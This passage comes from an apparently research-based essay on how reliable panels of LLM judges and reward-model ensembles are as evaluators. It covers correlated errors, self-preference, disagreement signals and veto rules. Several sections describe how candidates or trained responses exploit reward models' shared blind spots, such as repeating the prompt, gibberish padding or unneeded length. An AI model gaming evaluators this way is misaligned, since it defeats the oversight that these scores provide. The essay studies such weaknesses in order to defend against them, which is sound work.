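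The panel also reduced favouritism. On one dataset of harder questions, each model that also served as a judge scored itself more generously than the other judges did. On another, the differences between the panel's and the human estimates of the models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5's estimates.

### Nine judges from seven developers

Kohli tested a larger panel of more recent models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli split the items in each of three datasets into thirds by how much people disagreed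 on them, then drew 1,000 items per dataset, with equal numbers from each third.

On the main dataset, MNLI, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.18 independent judges. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. All nine chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was correct on 90.9% of them and wrong on the other 29.

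The table adds two more inference datasets and RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Independent voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation of judges that are individually as accurate as the real ones but make their errors independently. For the inference datasets, the simulation worked as follows.

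1. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed.
2. For each judge and group, a table recorded how often the judge gave each label when a particular label was correct. A judge that often mistakes a neutral sentence for a contradiction keeps that habit in the simulation.
3. For each item, the simulation drew nine votes at random from the judges' tables and took the majority. It repeated this 10,000 times.

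The grouping builds some shared difficulty into the simulation, since all the judges do worse on contested items. This shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94% with three groups, and 13.5% with ten. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what models find hard. An item that people find easy may still mislead every model. The simulation counts this as a failure of independence, which is appropriate for a system that relies on the panel.

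The result barely changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the judges' output more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Contested labels and the difference from selection

Some of the judges' errors may not be real mistakes. If people split 52 to 48 on an item, every judge that gives the minority answer counts as wrong. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the most contested third. Across all 51, an average of 35% of the human labellers agreed with the panel's answer.

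In Kohli's comparison with people, ten human labels drawn independently at random for each MNLI item had an effective number of 5.8. By the formula for the effective number, contested items alone therefore produced a correlation of about 0.08. The judges' correlation was 0.39, so most of it must have another source.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, avoid the problem by comparing the panel's votes with the full distribution of human labels. If 60% of people choose one label and 30% another, the ideal panel splits its votes in the same way. On samples from the same three inference datasets, 32 judges came about as close to the human distribution as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn human labels would. If further judges resembled the existing ones, even an unlimited panel would be worth no more than 4.0 human labels. Measured against the majority label, as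 in Kohli's study, the 32 judges had an effective number of only 2.0 to 2.2.

A more important limit is that these studies measure classification, whereas a selection system has to pick the best of several candidates. Errors that shift every candidate's score equally don't affect selection, because they leave the ranking unchanged, but errors that all the judges share can matter more. If 5% of bad candidates fooled every judge, a set of 16 bad candidates would include at least one of them 56% of the time. RewardBench comes closest to selection because its judges compare responses, and it had the lowest effective number of the four datasets. But each comparison involves only two responses, and nobody searched for responses that would fool the panel.

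### The average judge and the best judge

Kohli says his results differ from those of Verga and colleagues because they compared their panel with the average judge, while he compared his with the best. That isn't quite accurate, since the tables in Verga and colleagues' paper show GPT-4 and every panel member separately. Still, the distinction between average and best explains most of the conflict.

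On MNLI, Kohli's judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. The panel beat that average by 4.5 percentage points but beat the best judge by only 0.2. In the earlier study, the panel's kappa was 0.02 to 0.03 above its members' average on every question-answering dataset, and within 0.014 of the best member's. Panels did clearly worse than their best member when one judge was much better than the rest. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84.2% of the time, but the other judges often outvoted it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern with models answering legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3%, while the best model alone reached 90.5%.

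The task may explain some of the remaining difference. The judges in the 2024 study had a reference answer, so shared factual misconceptions could distort their verdicts less.

A developer without labelled examples does not know which judge is best, and the best judge can change with the task. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI. Anyone who chose Claude because of its SNLI result would have got 68.3% on MNLI, almost four points below the panel. A panel is therefore reasonable protection against choosing the wrong judge, but a few hundred labelled examples could well help more than eight additional judges.

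### How much the developer matters

Kohli's data suggest that most of the judges' shared error remains when an ensemble mixes model families, contrary to the assumption in the previous section's invented example. The two pairs of judges from the same company had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. By the formula for the effective number, five judges from one company would be equivalent to about 1.82 independent judges, and five from different companies to about 1.96.

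In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, GPT-4o and Claude 0.59, and Mistral and DeepSeek 0.56. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven companies had an effective number of 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for panels of seven drawn from the nine judges. The best judges from each company tended to fail on the same items.

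Other tests have given similar results. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) had 15 models answer benchmark questions. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder benchmark, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference in shared error between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

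A mixed panel can still be better than one model sampled several times. Even two models from one company, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, differ more than two fine-tunes of the same model do. Chen also found that a mixture of different models did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

### More judges and better voting rules

Adding judges to a panel soon stops helping. The first five of Kohli's nine judges provided 90% of the full panel's effective number of judges. Removing a single judge improved the panel's accuracy on MNLI in six of nine cases, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro improved it most, by 1.3 points.

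Perhaps a majority vote wastes information that a better rule could use. Kohli tried three alternatives:

- The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, without knowing the correct labels.
- Accuracy weighting gives better judges more influence, using known labels for part of the data.
- Correlation weighting also uses known labels and works much like the covariance weighting that Afrin and Shihab tested.

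The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent voting on any dataset. Correlation weighting closed 21% on RewardBench, raising accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1%, but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. Weights that depend on estimated correlations seem too unstable to rely on here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was more accurate than the best panel result on RewardBench.

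Li and colleagues improved panels slightly by choosing their members more carefully. They started with the five or seven most accurate of 32 judges and replaced one or two of them. In all eight combinations of panel size and dataset, some replacement raised both the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and a measure of its diversity. The judges removed ranked among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. A weaker judge can thus help a panel more than another strong one that makes the same mistakes as the other members. However, finding the right replacement required known labels.

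### Why models from different companies err alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, most of them answering multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with an expected one third if wrong answers were random. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

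A regression related this agreement to the models' characteristics. On the smaller leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than two average models did. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 points, a shared architecture 8, and higher accuracy 5. So a shared developer matters in some data, but accurate models agree more even when different companies build them. This is a problem for panels, because a developer would naturally want to fill one with the most accurate judges.

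Models choose the same wrong answer partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In the Colombian law test, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for judging how alike two models are, but a shared mistake harms a panel equally whatever makes it tempting.

Mistakes in the answer key are another possible reason, because they make accurate models appear to err together. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors in the key, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. The correlation between two models' average errors on each item was still about 0.65 after allowing for extreme values. Similar training text is one possible cause of the remaining correlation, according to the study.

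Language models' forecasting errors seem to be more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but it comes from earlier research, probably on different questions.

### Judges that reward their own mistakes

The models that judge answers also resemble the models that write them. A judge without a reference answer relies on its own knowledge, so it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge usually overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, which correctly answered some questions that the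 judge got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are with the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the two models being compared have that accuracy but agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

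Nine judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

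Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, newer judges will be individually more accurate, but they will share more mistakes with each other and with the model whose candidates they score.

### Mistakes that every judge makes

Pairwise correlations, which give the effective number, can hide the errors that matter most for worst-case scoring, those that every judge makes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly approves half of the bad candidates, and the errors of any two judges are uncorrelated. If the three err fully independently, 12.5% of the bad candidates get past all of them. But none do if each bad candidate gets past either no judge or exactly two, with all four of these patterns equally common. If each instead gets past either exactly one judge or all three, again with the four patterns equally common,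 25% get past the whole panel.

Chen proves that any method that picks one of the models' own answers, including every kind of vote, must fail on questions that all the models miss. Chen also ran 67 models from 21 companies on competition mathematics, and all of them missed the same 17 of the 330 questions that every model had attempted, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%, about eight questions. Seventeen is a small number, but even the lower end of the 95% interval for the share, 3.0% to 8.1%, is above the prediction.

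The same models all missed 12.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions when they had to write the answers themselves. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model will often guess correctly. Judges usually choose among a few verdicts, so they may all be wrong less often than models that write their own answers. However, Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items with three possible labels.

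### Scoring answers against a rubric

Many evaluations now give judges a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Precise criteria could make judges more accurate without making their errors more varied. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers without writing any text. Each gave 5,003 verdicts on the same essays, chatbot replies and dialogues.

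Jev made many of the same mistakes as the three judges, despite its different design. Rao and Callison-Burch compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors on criteria with graded levels with the three judges' verdicts on the same cases. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that answer in other cases with the same criterion and human label. The companies' more expensive models repeated the errors nearly as often. For a second model of Jev's type, built by Perplexity, the judges gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%.

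Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the verdicts into juries that used the median, but no jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. On all seven sets of texts with graded criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human scores. Some of this may come from the rubrics, because the human raters had the original instructions while the models read rewritten versions. The models may therefore all have missed the same unwritten conventions. If so, adding examples of how people scored could help more than adding judges.

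### Preference for the judge's own family

A mixed panel can reduce favouritism towards a judge's own model family, because this error differs between judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers written by models from those families. They used 194 prompts and showed every pair of answers in both orders, for 9,312 judgments.

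Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias toward its own model family by comparing its support for that family's answers with the support from the other judges. Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers confuses bias with quality. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, with an advantage of 16 points, and Yi looked unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

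Familiarity may explain much of this effect. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to answers from their own family as to answers from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since text that a judge can predict well might also deserve a higher score.

When one judge came from the same family as the model that wrote one of the two answers, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel with all four families. However, the models were fairly old and their judgments were inconsistent. Reversing the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

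In best-of-n, one model usually writes all the candidates, so a fixed bonus for its family doesn't change their ranking. Favouritism matters more when several models propose candidates, as in Drexler's scheme. A balanced panel gives each represented family a similar bonus but gives none to candidates from a family without a judge on the panel. A preference for predictable text could affect the ranking even when one model writes all the candidates, and a mixed panel would not remove this bias if judges from different families find the same answers predictable.

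## What disagreement between evaluators reveals and what it misses

Judges from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. That would matter less if evaluators disagreed whenever a score was badly wrong, because a system could then lower the scores of disputed candidates or send them to a person for review. The second premise in the case for using several evaluators is that errors show up as disagreement.

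### Why evaluators disagree

Evaluators can give the same candidate different scores for three quite different reasons.

- They have seen too little data. Several reward models can fit the same few thousand comparisons and still differ about an unfamiliar kind of answer. More labels would bring them closer together.
- People themselves differ. Some readers prefer a blunt answer and others a gentle one, and more labels only measure the split more precisely.
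- The evaluators use different scales. This disagreement disappears once the scores have a common zero and unit.

An ensemble of evaluators that give probabilities can distinguish a lack of data from a split among people. Suppose five reward models each estimate the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B. If all five estimates are 50%, the models agree that people are evenly split. If the estimates are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the models disagree about what people prefer. Either way, the variance of one person's choice is p(1−p) = 0.25, where p is the average estimate. When the models agree, all of that variance comes from the split among people. When they disagree, 0.08 is variance between the models' estimates, which more data could remove, and 0.17 is the average variance that the models attribute to the split among people.

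If a panel of judges only votes, a 3–2 split can mean either that the judges know too little or that people would also have split 3–2, and the vote doesn't show which.

### An early test with reward models

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving estimated that 100,000 human comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work, so they tested whether an ensemble could pick out the comparisons most worth labelling. At each step they drew 16 pairs of summaries at random, and a selection rule chose one pair to label, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One rule chose the pair on which the models' estimates varied most, another chose the pair on which the model was least certain, and a third used the preferences of one randomly chosen member of the ensemble. None of the rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing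 at random.

The least-certain rule probably failed because it favours questions people disagree on. Variance between members should avoid that problem, so a second experiment tested whether variance was a poor guide to error.

1. Gleave and Irving trained a reference model on all the human comparisons.
2. They drew artificial labels from the reference model's probabilities and trained an ensemble on part of this data.
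3. For each comparison, they measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its probabilities and the reference model's.
4. They compared the ranking of comparisons by error with their ranking by variance between members.

The rank correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and its error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so uncertainty accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error rank. The paper attributes this to the members' shared pretraining. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also makes the members alike. The paper suggests that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough. This seems doubtful, because extra members only measure the variance between fine-tuning runs more precisely and do not expose errors that every run inherits.

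The study covered only summarization, where random choice may be hard to beat. Gleave and Irving note that choosing by disagreement had helped in about three quarters of the tasks in earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games. A newer pilot by Afrin and Shihab was inconclusive. They trained a language model either on prompts where the evaluators disagreed or on the same number of random prompts. In three paired runs, choosing by disagreement led to higher scores from a separate evaluator than random choice did, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, and the 95% interval for the average difference ran from −0.023 to 0.069.

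The quality of the uncertainty estimate also depends on the starting model. *RewardUQ* gives each response a range of scores, the ensemble's mean plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The ensemble counts as confident about which of two responses is better if their ranges do not overlap, and the study measures how often these confident choices are right or wrong. Model size and starting point affected the results most. Most earlier work started from general language models and could have done better with models already tuned to predict preferences.

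### Disagreement measures only individual error

True quality and shared error are the same for every evaluator, so they cancel when we subtract the mean score from each score, and only individual errors are left. Afrin and Shihab derive what this implies for J evaluators with independent individual errors:

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × individual variance

Disagreement here means the variance that UWO penalizes, and differences between the evaluators' offsets add to it. The factor (J − 1)/J appears because the mean moves partly with each evaluator's error. The variance of the mean error is the shared variance plus the individual variance divided by J, so unlike disagreement, it includes the shared error.

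One panel of five evaluators has a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 and individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. A second panel of five has no shared error and individual errors with a standard deviation of 1. The last two rows of the table use the earlier example, in which a system picks the highest-scoring of 16 candidates.

| | Mostly shared error | Only individual error |
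|---|---|---|
| Error variance of one evaluator | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.032 | 0.8 |
| Variance of the mean error | 1.008 | 0.2 |
| Winner's quality | 1.25 | 1.61 |
| Overstatement | 1.26 | 0.32 |

Individually, the evaluators in the two panels are almost equally accurate. But a developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would get the one whose mean error has five times the variance, and whose five evaluators together pick no better than a single evaluator.

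Disagreement can also fail to show which candidates a panel has misjudged. If individual errors are independent, normal and equally large for all candidates, their mean is statistically independent of their spread. The evaluators then disagree no more about a candidate that the panel overrates by a point than about one it scores correctly, so a variance penalty only adds noise. Disagreement becomes informative when some candidates are harder to score than others, or when a trick fools only part of the panel. The earlier trick gets a candidate of quality −2 a score of 10. If it fools one of five evaluators and the others are accurate, the variance is 23, but if it fools all five, the variance is zero.

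Disagreement between reward models can predict low quality much better for some responses than for others. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models with different seeds on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reference model. For ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05. They then trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and the other very low, and for these the correlation was −0.70. They conclude that a penalty on disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise, while very high disagreement is a useful warning. Part of the stronger correlation may come from the search, since it looked for responses that a model trained on the reference's labels scored very low.

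Disagreement does not reliably indicate that a response is unfamiliar to the evaluators. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), more conservative training moved language models' responses closer to the reward models' training data, yet the reward model ensemble became more uncertain about them.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Disagreement between evaluators misses errors they share, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation can find those errors without additional information or assumptions.

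1. Write each evaluator's score for a candidate as q + c + u, where q is quality, c is shared error and u is that evaluator's individual error.
2. Choose any quantity h that varies between candidates and averages zero over them. It might be half a point for long answers and minus half a point for short ones, if the two are equally common.
3. Suppose the true quality were q + h instead of q, and the shared error c − h instead of c.
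4. The sum (q + h) + (c − h) + u equals q + c + u, so every evaluator gives every candidate exactly the same score as before.
5. Anything calculated from the scores is therefore the same too, including their mean, their variance, the correlations between them and any vote. Only the shared error has changed, so no such calculation can determine it.

In the example, either long answers are a point better than short ones, or every evaluator overrates them by a point. A thousand more evaluators that score the same way would not show which is true. Methods such as CARE avoid this problem by making assumptions about the structure of shared biases. Kohli could measure how often nine judges erred together only because he had human labels.

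Disagreement can still prove that at least one evaluator is making mistakes. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds alarms from this fact. Suppose two judges mark 100 answers as right or wrong and disagree on 30. One judge must be mistaken each time, so at least one of them has made 15 or more mistakes. If a developer requires 90% accuracy from each judge, they can tell that at least one falls short without having any correct labels. The full method uses linear programming to find every combination of accuracies that fits the judges' verdicts.

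*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) applies such an alarm to 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, each with three possible verdicts. Given their disagreements, two judges could not both have been right more than 46% of the time on every type of verdict. According to the paper, logic alone can never show that judges who agree are wrong. If the two judges in the example had agreed on all 100 answers, any accuracy from 0% to 100% would have been possible.

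Unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's panel was unanimously wrong 29 times. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that in up to 28% of its comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

### Checking a sample of winners

Finding errors that the evaluators share requires information from outside the ensemble, such as human judgments, known answers or the results of running submitted code. Checking every candidate this way would make the ensemble unnecessary, so a developer has to choose a sample to check.

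The sample to check should come from the winners of searches. Suppose again that one candidate in 1,000 contains a trick that fools every evaluator. A random sample of 100 candidates would include the trick only about 10% of the time. But a candidate with the trick wins 63% of searches through 1,000 candidates, so checking the winners of five searches would reveal it more than 99% of the time.

A small sample of exact checks is also enough to estimate a large overstatement. For the panel with mostly shared error, checking 25 winners would estimate the average overstatement of 1.26 with a standard error of about 0.16. The panel's disagreement of 0.032 would not have revealed it. Similarly, in the four-model experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, only the known answers to the mathematics problems revealed the collapse in accuracy.

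Proving a limit on an ensemble's error takes far more checked pairs of answers than estimating the error. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on the variance of the error that holds even if the errors are not normally distributed. The limit is the estimated variance plus a safety margin that shrinks only with the square root of the number of checked pairs. With 80 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, the estimate was typically 0.017 and the margin about 0.61, which made the guarantee useless. They calculate that shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

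### Using two references

The outside check may make errors of its own. If these are independent of the evaluators' errors, they make the evaluators' shared error look larger than it is. They don't change the disagreement between evaluators, because they cancel out when one evaluator's score is subtracted from another's.

Afrin and Shihab remove this distortion with a second reference. Let e be the ensemble's true error on a candidate, and let a and b be the errors of the two references, so that the ensemble's measured errors are e − a and e − b. If all three errors average zero and are independent of one another, the average of (e − a)² is the variance of e plus the variance of a, while the average of (e − a)(e − b) is just the variance of e. In a simulation where e had a variance of 0.625 and each reference's error had a variance of 1, the estimate was 1.626 with one reference and 0.623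 with two.

A second reference does not help if both references share the ensemble's errors. If both made exactly the errors shared within the first panel in the table, the estimated variance would be 0.008 instead of 1.008. Two reward models are therefore a risky pair of references, even if they come from different developers. An exact test paired with a human or model judge would be safer, because the two are less likely to err for the same reason.

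Tests on real data have not yet confirmed that the correction works. In Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics, two reference reward models from different families ranked a correct answer first on 73% and 66% of the problems that had one among the candidates. The small ensemble they were meant to check did so on 62%. On a programming test, no candidate passed the exact check, so it could not separate good candidates from bad ones.

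### Adding an evaluator of a different kind

Adding an evaluator that does not share the panel's errors makes those errors visible as disagreement. In the panel with mostly shared error, the expected squared difference between two members' scores is 0.08. If a sixth evaluator has independent error with variance 1, the expected squared difference between its score and the panel's mean is about 2.

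The sixth evaluator should then get much more than one-sixth of the weight. A plain average of all six has an error variance of 0.73 because the five similar evaluators still dominate it. Giving half the weight to the sixth evaluator and half to the mean of the other five reduces the variance to 0.50.

Finding an evaluator that doesn't share the others' mistakes is harder than finding another model. Even Jev, despite its different design, shared most of its confident mistakes with ordinary judges. Bukharin and colleagues designed responses to fool a Llama-based reward model. People confirmed that the response was worse than an ordinary one in 83% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 71% and Llama 405B in only 24%. The models had to give the same verdict with the two responses in either order, which lowers their figures somewhat, but Llama 405B, which is from the same family as the reward model, missed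 most of the failures. However, it confirmed 99% of the failures among responses that fooled a Gemma-based reward model.

Exact tests are the clearest example of a different kind of evaluator, but they cover only part of what people want. A program can pass every test and still be hard to read or maintain.

### Training evaluators to disagree

A developer could also train ensemble members to differ on unfamiliar inputs, so that they share fewer errors there. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training photographs that show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognises the animals and one that recognises the backgrounds would both be perfect on the training data, but they would differ about a cow in the desert. Ordinary training tends to give every ensemble member the simpler rule.

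Their method has three steps.

1. Train a network with several output layers, called heads, so that each head classifies the labelled photographs correctly.
2. At the same time, use unlabelled photographs from the new setting and push the heads' predictions on them towards statistical independence. Rewarding plain opposition would not be enough, because a head could reverse another's answers while still looking only at the background.
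3. Label the few new photographs on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets them right.

In one test, every waterbird in the training data appeared on water and every landbird on land. The method reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Applying the third step to the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so the gain came from training the heads to differ. But on photographs of faces, with settings chosen for the hardest group, the method reached only 55.0% on that group, compared with 81.1% for the best competing method.

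In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues train models one after another. The first learns normally from labelled data. The second learns from the same data but is also penalized for agreeing with the first on unlabelled, unfamiliar inputs. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty is −log of the probability that two answers, one drawn independently from each model, would differ. If both models give "yes" a probability of 90%, that probability is 18% and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model instead gives "yes" 10%, the probability rises to 82% and the penalty drops to 0.20.

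The penalty has a theoretical justification. If some model is right on both the training data and the unfamiliar inputs, then it is among the models that fit the training data, so the first model's error on the unfamiliar inputs cannot exceed its largest disagreement with any of those models. Training a second model to disagree as much as possible while still fitting the training data only estimates this worst case, because training may not find the model that disagrees most.

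Training a reward model to disagree with the others on unlabelled examples could address the errors that lead reward models to keep rewarding ever longer summaries. Suppose four reward models add 3 points for 30 needless sentences, while a fifth, trained to disagree on very long summaries, subtracts 3. The mean is 1.8 and the variance 5.76, so under uncertainty-weighted scoring with λ = 0.5, which subtracts half the variance from the mean, the padding changes the score by −1.08. However, the developer needs unlabelled examples of the responses that a search will reach, and these may not exist until the search has run. The fifth model could also mark down long summaries that need their length. Its disagreement shows that the training data do not determine which model is right, so someone still has to label examples to find out.

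No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied either method to reward models. The diversified LoRA ensembles of Zhai and colleagues do not count, because their training targets the members' weights rather than their scores. In the closest recent work, Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement to find a reward model's mistakes and then train the model to avoid them. They found weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed between 79% and 100% of the failures, depending on the reward model.

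They then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected answers, paired them with ordinary responses as the preferred ones, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. Language models trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones, though their peak quality in the simulated setting was only slightly higher. The process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Because the search looks for responses on which two reward models differ, it can miss bad responses that both rate highly.

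## What cautious scoring costs

Disagreement between evaluators doesn't reveal the errors they share, and it flags good candidates that they happen to score differently. The third premise in the case for using several evaluators is that penalizing disputed candidates loses few good ones. The loss depends on the number of evaluators, how similar they are, and whether the system rejects disputed candidates or examines them more closely.

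### More evaluators make the minimum harsher

Suppose each evaluator's score is normally distributed around a candidate's true quality with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other evaluators. Worst-case scoring, which uses the lowest score, then understates quality by 0.56 on average with two evaluators, 1.16 with five, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with 100. Adding evaluators brings the mean score closer to the true quality but keeps lowering the minimum, because each additional evaluator is another chance of an unusually low score.

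When evaluators' errors are correlated, the minimum score falls less far below the mean, because shared error moves all the scores together and only individual error separates them. With a correlation of ρ, the gap shrinks by a factor of √(1−ρ). At ρ = 0.4, it is 0.90 standard deviations for five evaluators and 1.19 for ten.

Cautious scoring does not change the ranking on average if every candidate's scores have the same scatter. It matters when a system compares scores with a fixed standard. For example, the reward model in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) learns from choices in which labellers can reject every response, so a score of zero means a response is just good enough. A response one point above that standard should pass. But each evaluator has a 16% chance of scoring it below zero, so the minimum of five independent scores falls below zero 58% of the time, and the minimum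 of ten does so 82% of the time.

### Approval with a veto

A veto applies the same rule to yes-or-no verdicts. If each of five evaluators independently rejects a good candidate 5% of the time, the candidate passes all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the vetoes reject 23% of good candidates. Ten such evaluators would reject 40%.

In the next table, each evaluator also approves 20% of bad candidates. The correlated columns use a pairwise correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli measured among nine judges. Pairwise correlation does not determine how often all the evaluators agree, so these columns also assume that each candidate has its own rejection probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and that evaluators vote independently given that probability.

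| Evaluators with a veto | Good rejected, independent | Good rejected, correlated | Bad approved, independent | Bad approved, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 13% | 0.03% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 0.00001% | 1.8% |

When five evaluators each have a veto, correlation between them roughly halves the number of good candidates rejected, but it lets through over 100 times as many bad ones as independent evaluators would. Five correlated evaluators can still be worth using. If one candidate in ten is good, the share of good candidates among those approved rises from 35% with one evaluator to 71% with five correlated ones.

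Real panels can do much worse. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, asked three small judges from different developers whether short claims were true, without giving them any reference text. The researchers had made half of the claims false by changing a number. A majority vote approved 58% of the true claims and 43% of the false ones, while requiring all three judges to approve cut these figures to 27% and 20%. False claims made up 42% of the approved claims under either rule, so unanimity rejected about half of the true claims that the majority had approved without making the rest more reliable. Unanimity worked better when the researchers had replaced a name instead. It cut approval of true claims from 64% to 39%, but it also cut the share of false claims among those approved from 16% to 8%.

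In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested panels that approved a database query only if every judge did. They used 492 queries written by language models and ran them on ten databases to check which were correct. The judges were the six models that had been best at writing queries. Small panels of strong judges approved fewer wrong queries while still passing many correct ones, but the results depended significantly on which models were on the panel.

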